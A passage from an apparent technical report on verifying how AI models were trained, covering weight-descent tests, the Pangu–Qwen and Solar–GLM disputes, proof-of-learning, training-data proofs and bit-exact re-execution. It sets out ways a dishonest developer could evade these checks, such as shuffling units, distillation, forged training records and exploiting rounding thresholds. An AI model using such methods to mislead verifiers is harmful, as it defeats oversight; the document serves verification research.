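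These studies were designed to explain training rather than to catch a developer who hides its method, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not test their measure as a detector. A developer could probably defeat it easily. Nudging every weight to a neighbouring value would hide the trace of reinforcement learning, and freezing most weights during supervised fine-tuning would imitate it. The comparison also needs a genuine checkpoint from before the phase, which the finished model doesn't contain. Clause D is harder still to verify because it concerns which part of the output the reward covered, and two reinforcement-learning runs could differ in that but leave similar proportions of weights unchanged.

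### Testing whether one model descends from another

Verifiers have better tools for checking whether a developer started from someone else's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on the units in a feed-forward layer having no natural order. Suppose a layer has four units, and a verifier matches each unit in model A to the most similar one in model B. The matches will tend to be 1, 2, 3, 4 if B descends from A, but will be in a random order, such as 3, 1, 4, 2, if the models started from separate random weights. The test measures how close the order is to 1, 2, 3, 4 and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least that close if the models are independent.

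The verifier can therefore choose the false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.001 would wrongly flag about one in a thousand independent pairs. Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after it branched off. The test did not flag two models that shared an architecture and a dataset but had different random starting weights.

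A cheater can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that compares two arrays whose units have to be shuffled together. It still detected the relationship after they retrained any one feed-forward layer from scratch, but its false-positive rate isn't mathematically guaranteed.

Other tests compare different features of the weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares five methods at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs of models. The weakest method detected 37.4% of related pairs, and the paper's own method detected all of them. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false positives among 107 difficult unrelated pairs, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

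None of these tests detects distillation. A distilled student model can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to weight forensics. A developer could therefore move a banned model's abilities into a permitted one without failing any of these tests.

Similar outputs might be a better clue. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, count how often two models choose the same next token and compare that rate with the rate for unrelated control models. On models of up to 4 billion weights, their test found 80% to 90% of the related pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related. But the test is designed to detect derived models, such as fine-tuned copies, and they evaluated it only against developers who weren't trying to evade it.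 Li checks whether models give the same wrong answers about rare facts, which can distinguish models that share weights from ones retrained independently. Zhang and Goldstein warn that models with different origins can give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a common origin.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying the weights of an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

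Their method calculates the standard deviation of each attention array in every layer. This gives four curves per model, for queries, keys, values and outputs. They rescaled the curves and correlated them across models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that the curves stayed similar in a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled. Critics found a further clue in Huawei's released code. It contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost.

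Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said that it had made key innovations in the architecture and trained the model entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. On the copyright notice, the lab said that its team had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

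The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but Huawei could have done that and still trained new weights from scratch. The correlation is stronger evidence. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, the same statistic identified 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. But Yoon and colleagues say that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its history, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Models that two developers trained separately with similar designs and settings might therefore correlate more strongly than a typical unrelated pair. The published evidence makes common descent plausible but doesn't prove it, and Huawei's statement included no training record that outsiders could check.

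A similar dispute in South Korea in January 2026 ended differently. The head of Sionic AI claimed that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accusation was based on a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' norm weights. The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. It also streamed the event online.

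Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained why the original measure could mislead. Norm weights are mostly positive, so any two sets point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one rises where the other falls. Their correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −1.

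### Which clauses a checkpoint can settle

| Clause | Weights and inference code | Weights alone | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: decoder-only transformer | Yes, once the rule defines the term | Largely, after trying plausible ways to run them | No |
| B: reasoning passes only through text and cache | Yes, for the code supplied | No | No |
| C: next-token loss in pre-training | No | No | No |
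| D: no reward or penalty on reasoning text | No | No | No |
| E: no data from undeclared models | No | No | Weak clues at most |

The answers for clauses A and B also depend on the prover supplying the model it actually uses. The verifier could compare the supplied model's outputs with those of the public service, or check the model's hash against an earlier commitment. A prover that refuses to hand over the weights might prove facts about a committed copy in zero knowledge.

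Of the subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out, a checkpoint mostly helps with 1B, whether the declared model has the required properties. Descent tests can also help with 1A, whether the model was made as claimed, because they can expose a developer that falsely claims to have trained from scratch. But a developer that secretly started from another company's weights wouldn't necessarily break clause E, which mentions only training data. To use these tests, the regulator would need to add a clause requiring developers to declare their starting weights.

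## Can a saved training record prove how the weights were produced?

Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints when it was accused of copying a Chinese model. A record of a training run, or training transcript, can include the loss, the data, the rewards and the order of the phases, which the finished weights lack. But a developer that had broken the rule could write a false transcript, so the verifier needs a way to tell whether the transcript describes the run that produced the weights.

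### How proof-of-learning works

The best-known method comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They designed it for commercial disputes, such as two companies claiming the same model, or a customer who pays someone else to do the training and suspects them of skipping some of it. In both cases the prover has to show that it did the work. During training, it saves:

- the weights after every k steps;
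- a list of the examples in each batch;
- hashes of those examples;
- the settings, including the architecture, loss, optimiser and learning rate.

The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. If the training data are private, the prover can withhold them until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent the prover from substituting other data at that point.

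The verifier first examines the starting weights. These should either look like random numbers from a known distribution or come with a proof-of-learning of their own. It then loads a checkpoint W_t, runs the next k steps on the declared batches with the declared settings, and compares its result W′ with the prover's next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if

```
d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ
```

where d is a measure of distance and δ is a threshold. A common choice for d is to square the difference in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root.

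In the experiments, the test of the starting weights could distinguish one network's weights from fresh random ones after about seven training steps, and another's after a single step, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. A prover would therefore struggle to pass off a finished model's weights as a random starting point.

### Why the verifier needs a threshold

Even if a developer reports its training honestly, repeating the computation rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The differences start tiny but grow over many steps. Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 0 means identical weights and 1 means weights as far apart as those of two independently trained models. For a small image classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole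 run gave 0.955, even with the same starting weights and the same order of data. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

A verifier that re-ran training from the beginning would therefore learn little by comparing the final weights. Restarting from each saved checkpoint solves this, because the error can build up over only k steps. The threshold must be above the honest error but far below 1. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a plain-language companion article by the same team, sets it at about a hundredth of the distance between independent models.

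The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and datasets of 50,000 small images. Each run made 200 passes through the data (epochs) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in total. Saving one checkpoint per epoch kept the error well below 1, and many developers save that often anyway. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so 200 checkpoints take up roughly 216 megabytes at four bytes per weight. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained for 660,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 2.1 petabytes at two bytes per weight, not counting the optimiser's state.

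When fewer checkpoints are saved, the verifier has to repeat more training for each check. If an epoch has S steps, checkpoints are k steps apart, and the verifier checks Q segments per epoch, it repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. In a run with 390 steps per epoch and a checkpoint after every step, one check per epoch repeats 1/390 of the training, or about 0.26%. With one checkpoint per epoch, the same number of checks repeats the whole run.

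### Which segments to check

Jia and colleagues' verifier sorts the segments in each epoch by how far the weights moved and checks the largest movements first. Honest training usually moves the weights in small steps. A false record may contain a jump, because it has to connect weights the prover really trained to the weights the prover wants to claim. In a test with one such jump, the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. The verifier could find it by checking the largest step in each epoch, 200 steps in all. Checking 200 random steps would have found it with a probability of 1/390.

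Random checks work better when the false segments look ordinary, and the prover can't predict them. The sampling formula from the first section applies here too: if a fraction f of the segments is false, n random checks miss every false one with probability

```
(1 − f)^n
```

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 500 at random, the chance that it finds no false segment is 0.99^500, or about 0.66%. If only one segment in a million is false, that chance rises to 99.95%.

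| False segments in a run of one million | Chance that 500 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | Practically zero | About 30 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.66% | About 300 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 61% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 99.95% | 950,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single false segment, the verifier has to repeat 95% of the run. Making the segments longer doesn't help, because there are fewer of them but each takes more computation to check. If the 660,000-step run above had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 500 checks would repeat three-quarters of it. With a checkpoint after every step, the same 500 checks would repeat less than 0.1% of the run, but storing all the checkpoints would take about 2.1 million terabytes.

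*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reduced the storage the prover needs by a factor of 5 to 17. At the end of each epoch, the prover publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. The verifier then draws segments to check, using a random number generated after the commitment, and the prover can delete everything else. The measured detection rates roughly matched the formula, but the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run, mostly because the verifier also did a full reference run. Nguyen and colleagues also tested detectors that use summary statistics of the gradients to recognise false runs without repeating any training. None of them could tell an honest run from a fabricated one that replayed genuine statistics.

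The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it checks and never rejects an honest one. If it recognised only half of the false segments, the chance of missing a 1% violation with 500 checks would rise from 0.66% to about 8%. If honest segments failed one time in 1,000, 500 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 39% of honest runs. A failed check by itself is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it is a reason to repeat the segment and investigate.

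Many violations of a permitted design, such as an undeclared layer type or optimiser, would affect a large share of the segments, so a few checks might be enough to detect them. But a violation of clause D might affect only a short phase. In the example from the first section, reinforcement learning took about 1.4% of the chip-hours, so 500 checks spread evenly over those chip-hours would include about seven from that phase. The verifier would do better to sample each phase separately.

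### The security record

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that a false proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. But Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a prover could spoof the scheme with less computing than training takes. They also concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works. All seven of the scheme's inventors were among the paper's authors.

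Even the original claim would not have been enough for a regulator. In an ownership dispute, a thief gains little if forging the record costs as much as the original training. But a state that had trained a forbidden model might pay for a second run's worth of computing to make the model look compliant. The verifier needs evidence that only this record explains the weights, however much the prover is willing to spend.

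### Tying the record to its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a Proof-of-Training-Data as any scheme that meets this harder goal. The scheme must work against every prover with a feasible amount of computing, including one that uses more than the honest run did. The paper's own protocol adds two tests to proof-of-learning, but it is presented as an opening proposal, without a proof of security.

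The first takes away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a short number r of its choice:

```
s = H( H(d_1), H(d_2), ..., H(d_a), r )
```

Public random-number generators use the seed s to produce the starting weights and the order of the data. The number r lets the prover run several experiments on one dataset. Changing one character in one document changes s and the whole order. A prover that trained on one dataset and later claims to have used another must therefore also claim a different order, which the checkpoints are unlikely to fit.

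The second test checks this fit. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it hasn't trained on, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on the given text. If the held-out average is 3.00, texts from the segment just completed might average 2.94, an advantage of 0.06, while texts from a much earlier segment might average 2.98, an advantage of 0.02. In a genuine record, the advantage for each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint that immediately follows. The held-out texts come from the end of the random order, so the prover can't choose them to support its claim.

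They tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The same pattern appeared in public checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

The protocol exposed several kinds of false record. When the record switched from one training run to another halfway through, the weights jumped and the later checkpoints kept no advantage on the earlier data. Invented checkpoints between two real ones lacked the usual peak, and a sample of 1% of the data was enough to show this. The test also indicated when a prover had skipped even a small amount of its declared data.

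Undeclared extra data are harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure the loss on texts it doesn't have. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to a single training segment of ordinary web text. The test for recent data did not detect the code, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed that the record was false.

The new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, because the verifier measures about four losses for every 100 training texts and each measurement takes about a third as much compute as training on the text. Repeating suspicious segments of the training takes additional compute, and the verifier needs hardware that can do it.

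Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol would miss modest additions in a small number of segments and small direct changes to the weights. The first gap weakens the protocol for clause E, since a developer might need only a limited amount of text from a forbidden model. The protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training text as it goes, so the prover can't hash the full dataset in advance to fix the seed.

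The test for recent data also provides little evidence about the rest of the training method, because a model would probably show a temporary advantage on recent texts under many different optimisers and loss functions. To find out which ones the prover used, the verifier has to rerun segments of the training with the declared code.

### Later repairs

The original scheme requires the prover to reveal training data. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for signs of real data in the checkpoints instead. The verifier uses the prover's code and checkpoints to build a small artificial dataset that would move the weights along a similar path, then trains new models on it and tests them on real examples. If the checkpoints came from honest training, the artificial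 data should carry useful information from the real data, and the new models should do well.

They compared one honest record with seven forged ones for each of three image classifiers on two datasets. With the largest artificial datasets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest record always gave the highest accuracy, 7% to 41% above the best forgery in relative terms. With smaller artificial datasets, a forgery sometimes gave higher accuracy than the honest record.

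This suits a court choosing between rival owners. A regulator would usually have only one record, so it would need an absolute pass mark, which the scheme doesn't supply. The theoretical argument also assumes that a forger spends less than the honest trainer. Chang and colleagues say that their implementation still needs a strict security proof and that applying it to large language models would bring further difficulties. They also say the weakness in schemes based on repeating training is still unfixed, though they don't discuss Choi and colleagues' protocol.

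In 2026, several groups returned to repeating segments of training but changed what the verifier compares. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, because later operations such as capping large updates can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. It first repeats the declared training on different chips to measure how much gradients vary when training is honest. It then compares the whole distribution of differences with that range, since a single average could conceal a large change to a few weights.

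In their tests on language and image models, no attack succeeded, even one by an attacker who knew the rule. The original proof-of-learning check failed in at least one of the same settings. On Qwen3, an open language model, the prover could keep evidence only every 2,000 steps, and the system added 14.3% to training computation, excluding the initial calibration.

Su and colleagues address an easier problem than a regulator would face, though. In their setup, a customer publishes the starting model, data and method in advance and pays a company to do the training. They assume that most members of the checking committee are honest and that the company wants to keep its deposit. A government determined to break a treaty might accept losing a deposit. The system also covers only deviations that show up in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimiser's state.

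Liu and Sharma's system, mentioned in the first section, records every step without storing every checkpoint. After each update, it multiplies the weight matrices by fixed narrow matrices and hashes the much smaller results to produce a fingerprint. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to alter the weights between steps. The system also repeats randomly selected updates during training, while the full weights are still in memory.

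With this method, training a model with 2 billion weights on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. By repeating 1% of the updates, the method detected added, removed and replaced data with near certainty at the levels that could meaningfully poison a model. It was much better at detecting additions than Choi and colleagues' test for recent data.

In the practical version, the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their proposed uses. A state with a large intelligence service would have far more resources to attack the program, so a treaty would need a better-protected program or a different way to sign the records.

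### What a valid transcript shows about the design

Scher and Thiergart say that partly re-running a training transcript can verify practically all the properties of a run, including its architecture, settings and data. This follows if the transcript contains the full code, because the forward pass defines the architecture, and the loss, optimiser and data schedule define most of the training method. If the verifier runs this code and repeatedly arrives at the prover's checkpoints, it has good evidence that the code produced them. For the example rule, that would cover clauses A and C, and clause B as it applies to training. The verifier would still have to check that the developer runs the finished model in the same way.

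The verifier must also be able to read the code. Chang and colleagues assume that the prover submits its training algorithms as executable programs, and they note that it is hard to tell directly whether someone has manipulated them. Running such a program could confirm that it produced the weights, but the verifier might still not know whether the design is permitted. Repeating segments of the training run also would not expose the disguised update described earlier, in which a data file contains weights from elsewhere, because the verifier would get exactly the declared result.

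An honest mistake would pass for the same reason. A faithful transcript of Anthropic's faulty training would have included the error, so re-running a segment would have reproduced it and the checkpoints would have matched. Someone would still have needed to spot the breach of clause D in the code or the recorded rewards. Re-running segments therefore addresses how the model was produced (subgoal 1A), but other checks are needed to establish whether the run obeyed the rule (subgoal 1B).

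Clause E has a further difficulty, because a transcript can list every training text without showing who or what wrote it. If a developer used a forbidden model to write a million documents and then trained a permitted model on them, the transcript of the second run could still be complete and accurate. A false account of where the documents came from would not affect the checkpoints.

A full transcript is also more sensitive than the finished model. It contains the data, the code, the settings and the weights at many stages, which could show a competitor how to repeat the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) expects that provers would refuse to hand it over. Scher and Thiergart would therefore send the transcript to a data centre that both sides trust. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster cut off from outside networks. The prover would supply the full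 data and weights there only during verification, and the verifier would see hashes the rest of the time.

A transcript also can't rule out a second, secret run, because the record of the first would still be true. To discover the second run, the verifier needs evidence that the developer doesn't select. For example, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes having chips save snapshots of the weights during training. The developer would then have to explain each snapshot with a transcript.

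## Can an auditor re-run part of the training and get the same result?

A verifier who repeats a segment of training usually gets slightly different weights, so proof-of-learning has to accept any result within a threshold. Researchers have since found ways to make a repeated segment match bit for bit. They either change the training software so that it always rounds the same way, or record enough about the original run for a verifier to reproduce its rounding. Both approaches let the verifier drop the threshold, but the developer has to keep much stricter records, and training is often slower.

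### Why the same code gives different weights

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so a chip rounds almost every result it computes. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. The sum of 10^8, −10^8 and 1 therefore depends on which two numbers the chip adds first:

```
(10^8 − 10^8) + 1   =  0 + 1         =  1
10^8 + (−10^8 + 1)  =  10^8 − 10^8   =  0
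```

In the second line, the chip can't store −99,999,999. It rounds the number to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

Many of the sums in a training step have thousands of terms. The chip splits each of these sums among thousands of small processors and combines their partial results. The order in which it combines them can depend on the chip model, the software library, the batch size and the number of chips sharing the work.

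*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that in most programs this order stays fixed as long as the conditions do. Repeated runs then agree exactly, and results differ only when someone changes the hardware, the software or the batch size. The exceptions are programs that use "atomic" additions, in which each processor adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on small timing differences, so the same chip can give different results from one run to the next.

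Different types of chip also give different results for other reasons. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that some compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Each type of chip also has its own random number generator, which produces a different sequence from the same seed.

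These differences start in the last digits but spread, because each training step begins with the weights from the step before. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia chip, using the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical weights, but each type produced a different model. Generated text can diverge even sooner. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment with 12 combinations of hardware and settings, in which reasoning models' outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

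### What exact agreement adds

A threshold gives a dishonest prover room to alter the weights. In proof-of-learning, the threshold is about a hundredth of the distance between independent models. A prover that shifted the weights by the full threshold in the same direction in each of 100 segments could in principle cover that whole distance, and every segment would pass. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the successful forgeries of proof-of-learning to errors from nondeterminism.

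If re-running honest training always gives the same bits, the verifier can compare hashes. One undeclared document in a batch would almost certainly change the weights, and therefore their hash. The prover also has less to store, since a 32-byte hash can replace many of the checkpoints. But the verifier still checks only a sample of segments, so its chance of picking a false one follows the formula in the previous section.

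### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let the trainer and the auditor use different types of chip. Both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer's calculation, which removes most of the differences between their results. The rounded values still differ when two nearly equal results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. The trainer's chip gives 2.5001 and the auditor's gives 2.4999, which would round to 3 and 2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs "up", and the auditor follows the log and also gets 3. But copying every rounding direction would create new mismatches. If the trainer rounds 2.9999 up to 3, an auditor who has 3.0001 and also rounds up would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results close to the halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest.

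The auditor repeats the entire training run and builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the tree's root matches the trainer's, the audit is over. If not, the two parties compare the hashes just below the root and follow a branch that differs, continuing down until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where only the first matches. For a million checkpoints, this binary search takes about 20 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then examine the disputed interval.

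The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three chip types, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step. But the trainer doesn't know in advance which ones will need correcting, so it logs an entry for every value. For GPT-2, this took about 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a run of 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's, would produce over a million terabytes of logs even for a model as small as GPT-2.

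The log also gives the trainer some influence over the result. If n decisions fall close enough to a boundary, a dishonest trainer could try up to 2^n combinations and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant a chosen backdoor this way, because every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

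### Several providers and a referee

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) consider a client that pays at least two providers to run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the job.

The referee first looks for the training step where the providers diverged. Each provider sends the hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee picks the first interval where the providers' hashes differ at the end. The providers re-run that interval, save 20 checkpoints within it and send those hashes. Finding the step in a run of 660,000 steps takes five such rounds, and each provider repeats less than 6% of its work.

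The referee then looks inside the disputed step. A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each provider hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. At the first one where the records differ, there are three possibilities:

- If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the declared model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for a Merkle proof or checks the earlier operation that produced it.
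- If they report different outputs for the same input, the referee recomputes that operation, which takes around a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

This works only if honest providers always get the same bits, so Arun and colleagues also wrote a library called RepOps, which makes every supported chip do additions in the same order. The 2025 version handled only 32-bit arithmetic and one chip per provider.

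The referee will accept the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but may accept a false one if they all collude. Frontier developers are unlikely to give a second company their data and pay it to repeat a whole run, but a treaty could apply the procedure to sampled segments. The developer and a cluster trusted by the rival state would be the two providers, and an international body with modest hardware could settle any disagreement.

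Donaghy and colleagues, also at the company Gensyn, later extended RepOps to training on many chips. They used 48 Nvidia H100 chips to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, even one with a different type of chip, by computing the 48 chips' shares of the work in order and adding up the gradients exactly as the cluster did. One machine couldn't feasibly replay all 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers check a few each.

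### Checking blocks of layers

Even one training step of a large model may not fit in the memory of a protected machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that divides training into smaller blocks for this reason. It is meant for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model but aren't allowed to see its weights.

A block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight training steps. The provider records the activations (intermediate results) and gradients that cross the block's edges at every step. It also records the layers' weights and optimiser state at the block's start and end, and sends the customer hashes of all these records. Neighbouring blocks' records must match where the blocks meet, so the provider can't falsify one block without altering its neighbours or leaving a visible mismatch.

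After training, the customer chooses blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor in the provider's data centre, repeats the computation in those blocks and returns only the verdict. The customer has to trust this environment, and Jin and colleagues do not address attacks on it.

Checking only a sample of blocks can miss small changes. If a provider alters a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, the change may touch only one block, in which case checking half of all blocks would catch it only half the time. A customer worried about poisoned data is more likely to detect it by checking the blocks where data enter the model. In a test case with 10% poisoned examples, checking 10% of these input blocks gave a 97.8% chance of detection, while checking 20% of all blocks gave 35.9%.

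AFTUNE compares hashes exactly to check that stored records are unchanged, but it allows recomputed results to differ from those records up to a threshold. This threshold was a weakness for text generation in a common 16-bit format, because some harmful changes to the activations were no larger than ordinary rounding errors. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking generated text. In training, the attacks they tried required changes much larger than rounding errors, though a regulator would also have to consider attacks they didn't try.

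| System | Largest model tested | Added training time | Evidence stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights, fine-tuned | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | 18–22 MB of rounding logs per step |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion weights trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | 67% for the 1-billion model on a large chip, 374% on a small one; 126% for fine-tuning | A few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes of checkpoints for the 8-billion model |
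| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights, trained from scratch | About 5 times as long, or nearly 7 with a hash at every step | A checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash every step |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion weights, fine-tuned | 11–28% | 179–304 GB per 2,048 training examples |

### What determinism costs

OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown comes from matching results across very different chips. A verifier who owns the same type of chip as the developer needs determinism only on that type, which can slow training much less. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the extra time for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. It was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of it went into the backward pass through the attention layers.

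These figures apply when each chip stores part of the weights and processes its own examples. Frontier developers often add tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among several chips, so the chips have to add up their partial results in every layer. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fast standard method of adding them wasn't deterministic, and the two deterministic settings cut the bandwidth between chips by 64% and 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better of these settings could add 6–10% to the time per step, or less if the chips can calculate while they wait for data. They think a purpose-built program could remove most of this slowdown, but they haven't built one yet.

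According to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a program for computing attention, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. *DASH* reschedules the deterministic backward pass, making it up to 1.28 times as fast.

Reports from AI companies mostly concern inference, which means running a finished model. Thinking Machines Lab published programs whose output doesn't depend on the batch size. Cankaya puts the resulting loss of throughput at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for the baseline version and about 34% after another team, SGLang, improved it. The gap suggests that the loss depends heavily on the implementation and on what is measured. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the deterministic programs behind its V4 models. Cankaya treats these programs as evidence that determinism works at frontier scale.

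### Reproducing results on other hardware

Cankaya tried to reproduce results without changing the developer's software at all. Using two standard inference programs, he gave models the same prompts repeatedly and compared the outputs bit by bit. They were identical when he held five things constant:

- the type of chip
- the model's weights, in the number format actually used
- the way the chips divided the work
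- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each forward pass

Different chips of the same type, rented from two cloud companies, also gave identical outputs, except with some models whose weights were compressed to integers. Cankaya traced this variation to atomic additions in one program.

He then built an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and copies every rounding decision of four types of Nvidia chip. He had to reproduce the order of additions in each program and look up the chips' own approximations for functions such as exponentials. In one test on an attention block of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values. A verifier might therefore not need the developer's chips, which could help verifiers in countries that can't buy them.

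An auditor can also use rounding errors as evidence. Moving between two older versions of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, and adding other requests to the batch often changed the last digits. If a developer reports a batch of four but ran a fifth request for secret work, the mismatch could reveal it. The test fails when the additions happen in the same order for both batch sizes, as Cankaya found for some neighbouring sizes.

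*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated inference with the same model and input, and 4 of 20 repeats gave different tokens. It attributes this to the order of floating-point operations but doesn't identify the program responsible. Atomic additions could explain the variation, which would be consistent with Cankaya's findings.

The emulator also doesn't yet cover training, which adds the backward pass, the optimiser and the exchange of gradients between chips. Some standard programs for the backward pass use atomic additions, which can make results vary between runs, although deterministic alternatives exist. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, for use in auditing both training and inference. These multiplications account for most of the arithmetic in training, but a verifier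 would also need to match everything else.

Emulating training would also be slow. A step with 50 million tokens and 49 billion active weights takes roughly 1.5 × 10^19 operations. 100 server processors would need about a day to repeat that step, given the processor speed Cankaya assumes and the tenfold slowdown he allows for emulation. A treaty body could check some steps this way, but it would need real AI chips to check many.

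### Would a developer have to freeze everything?

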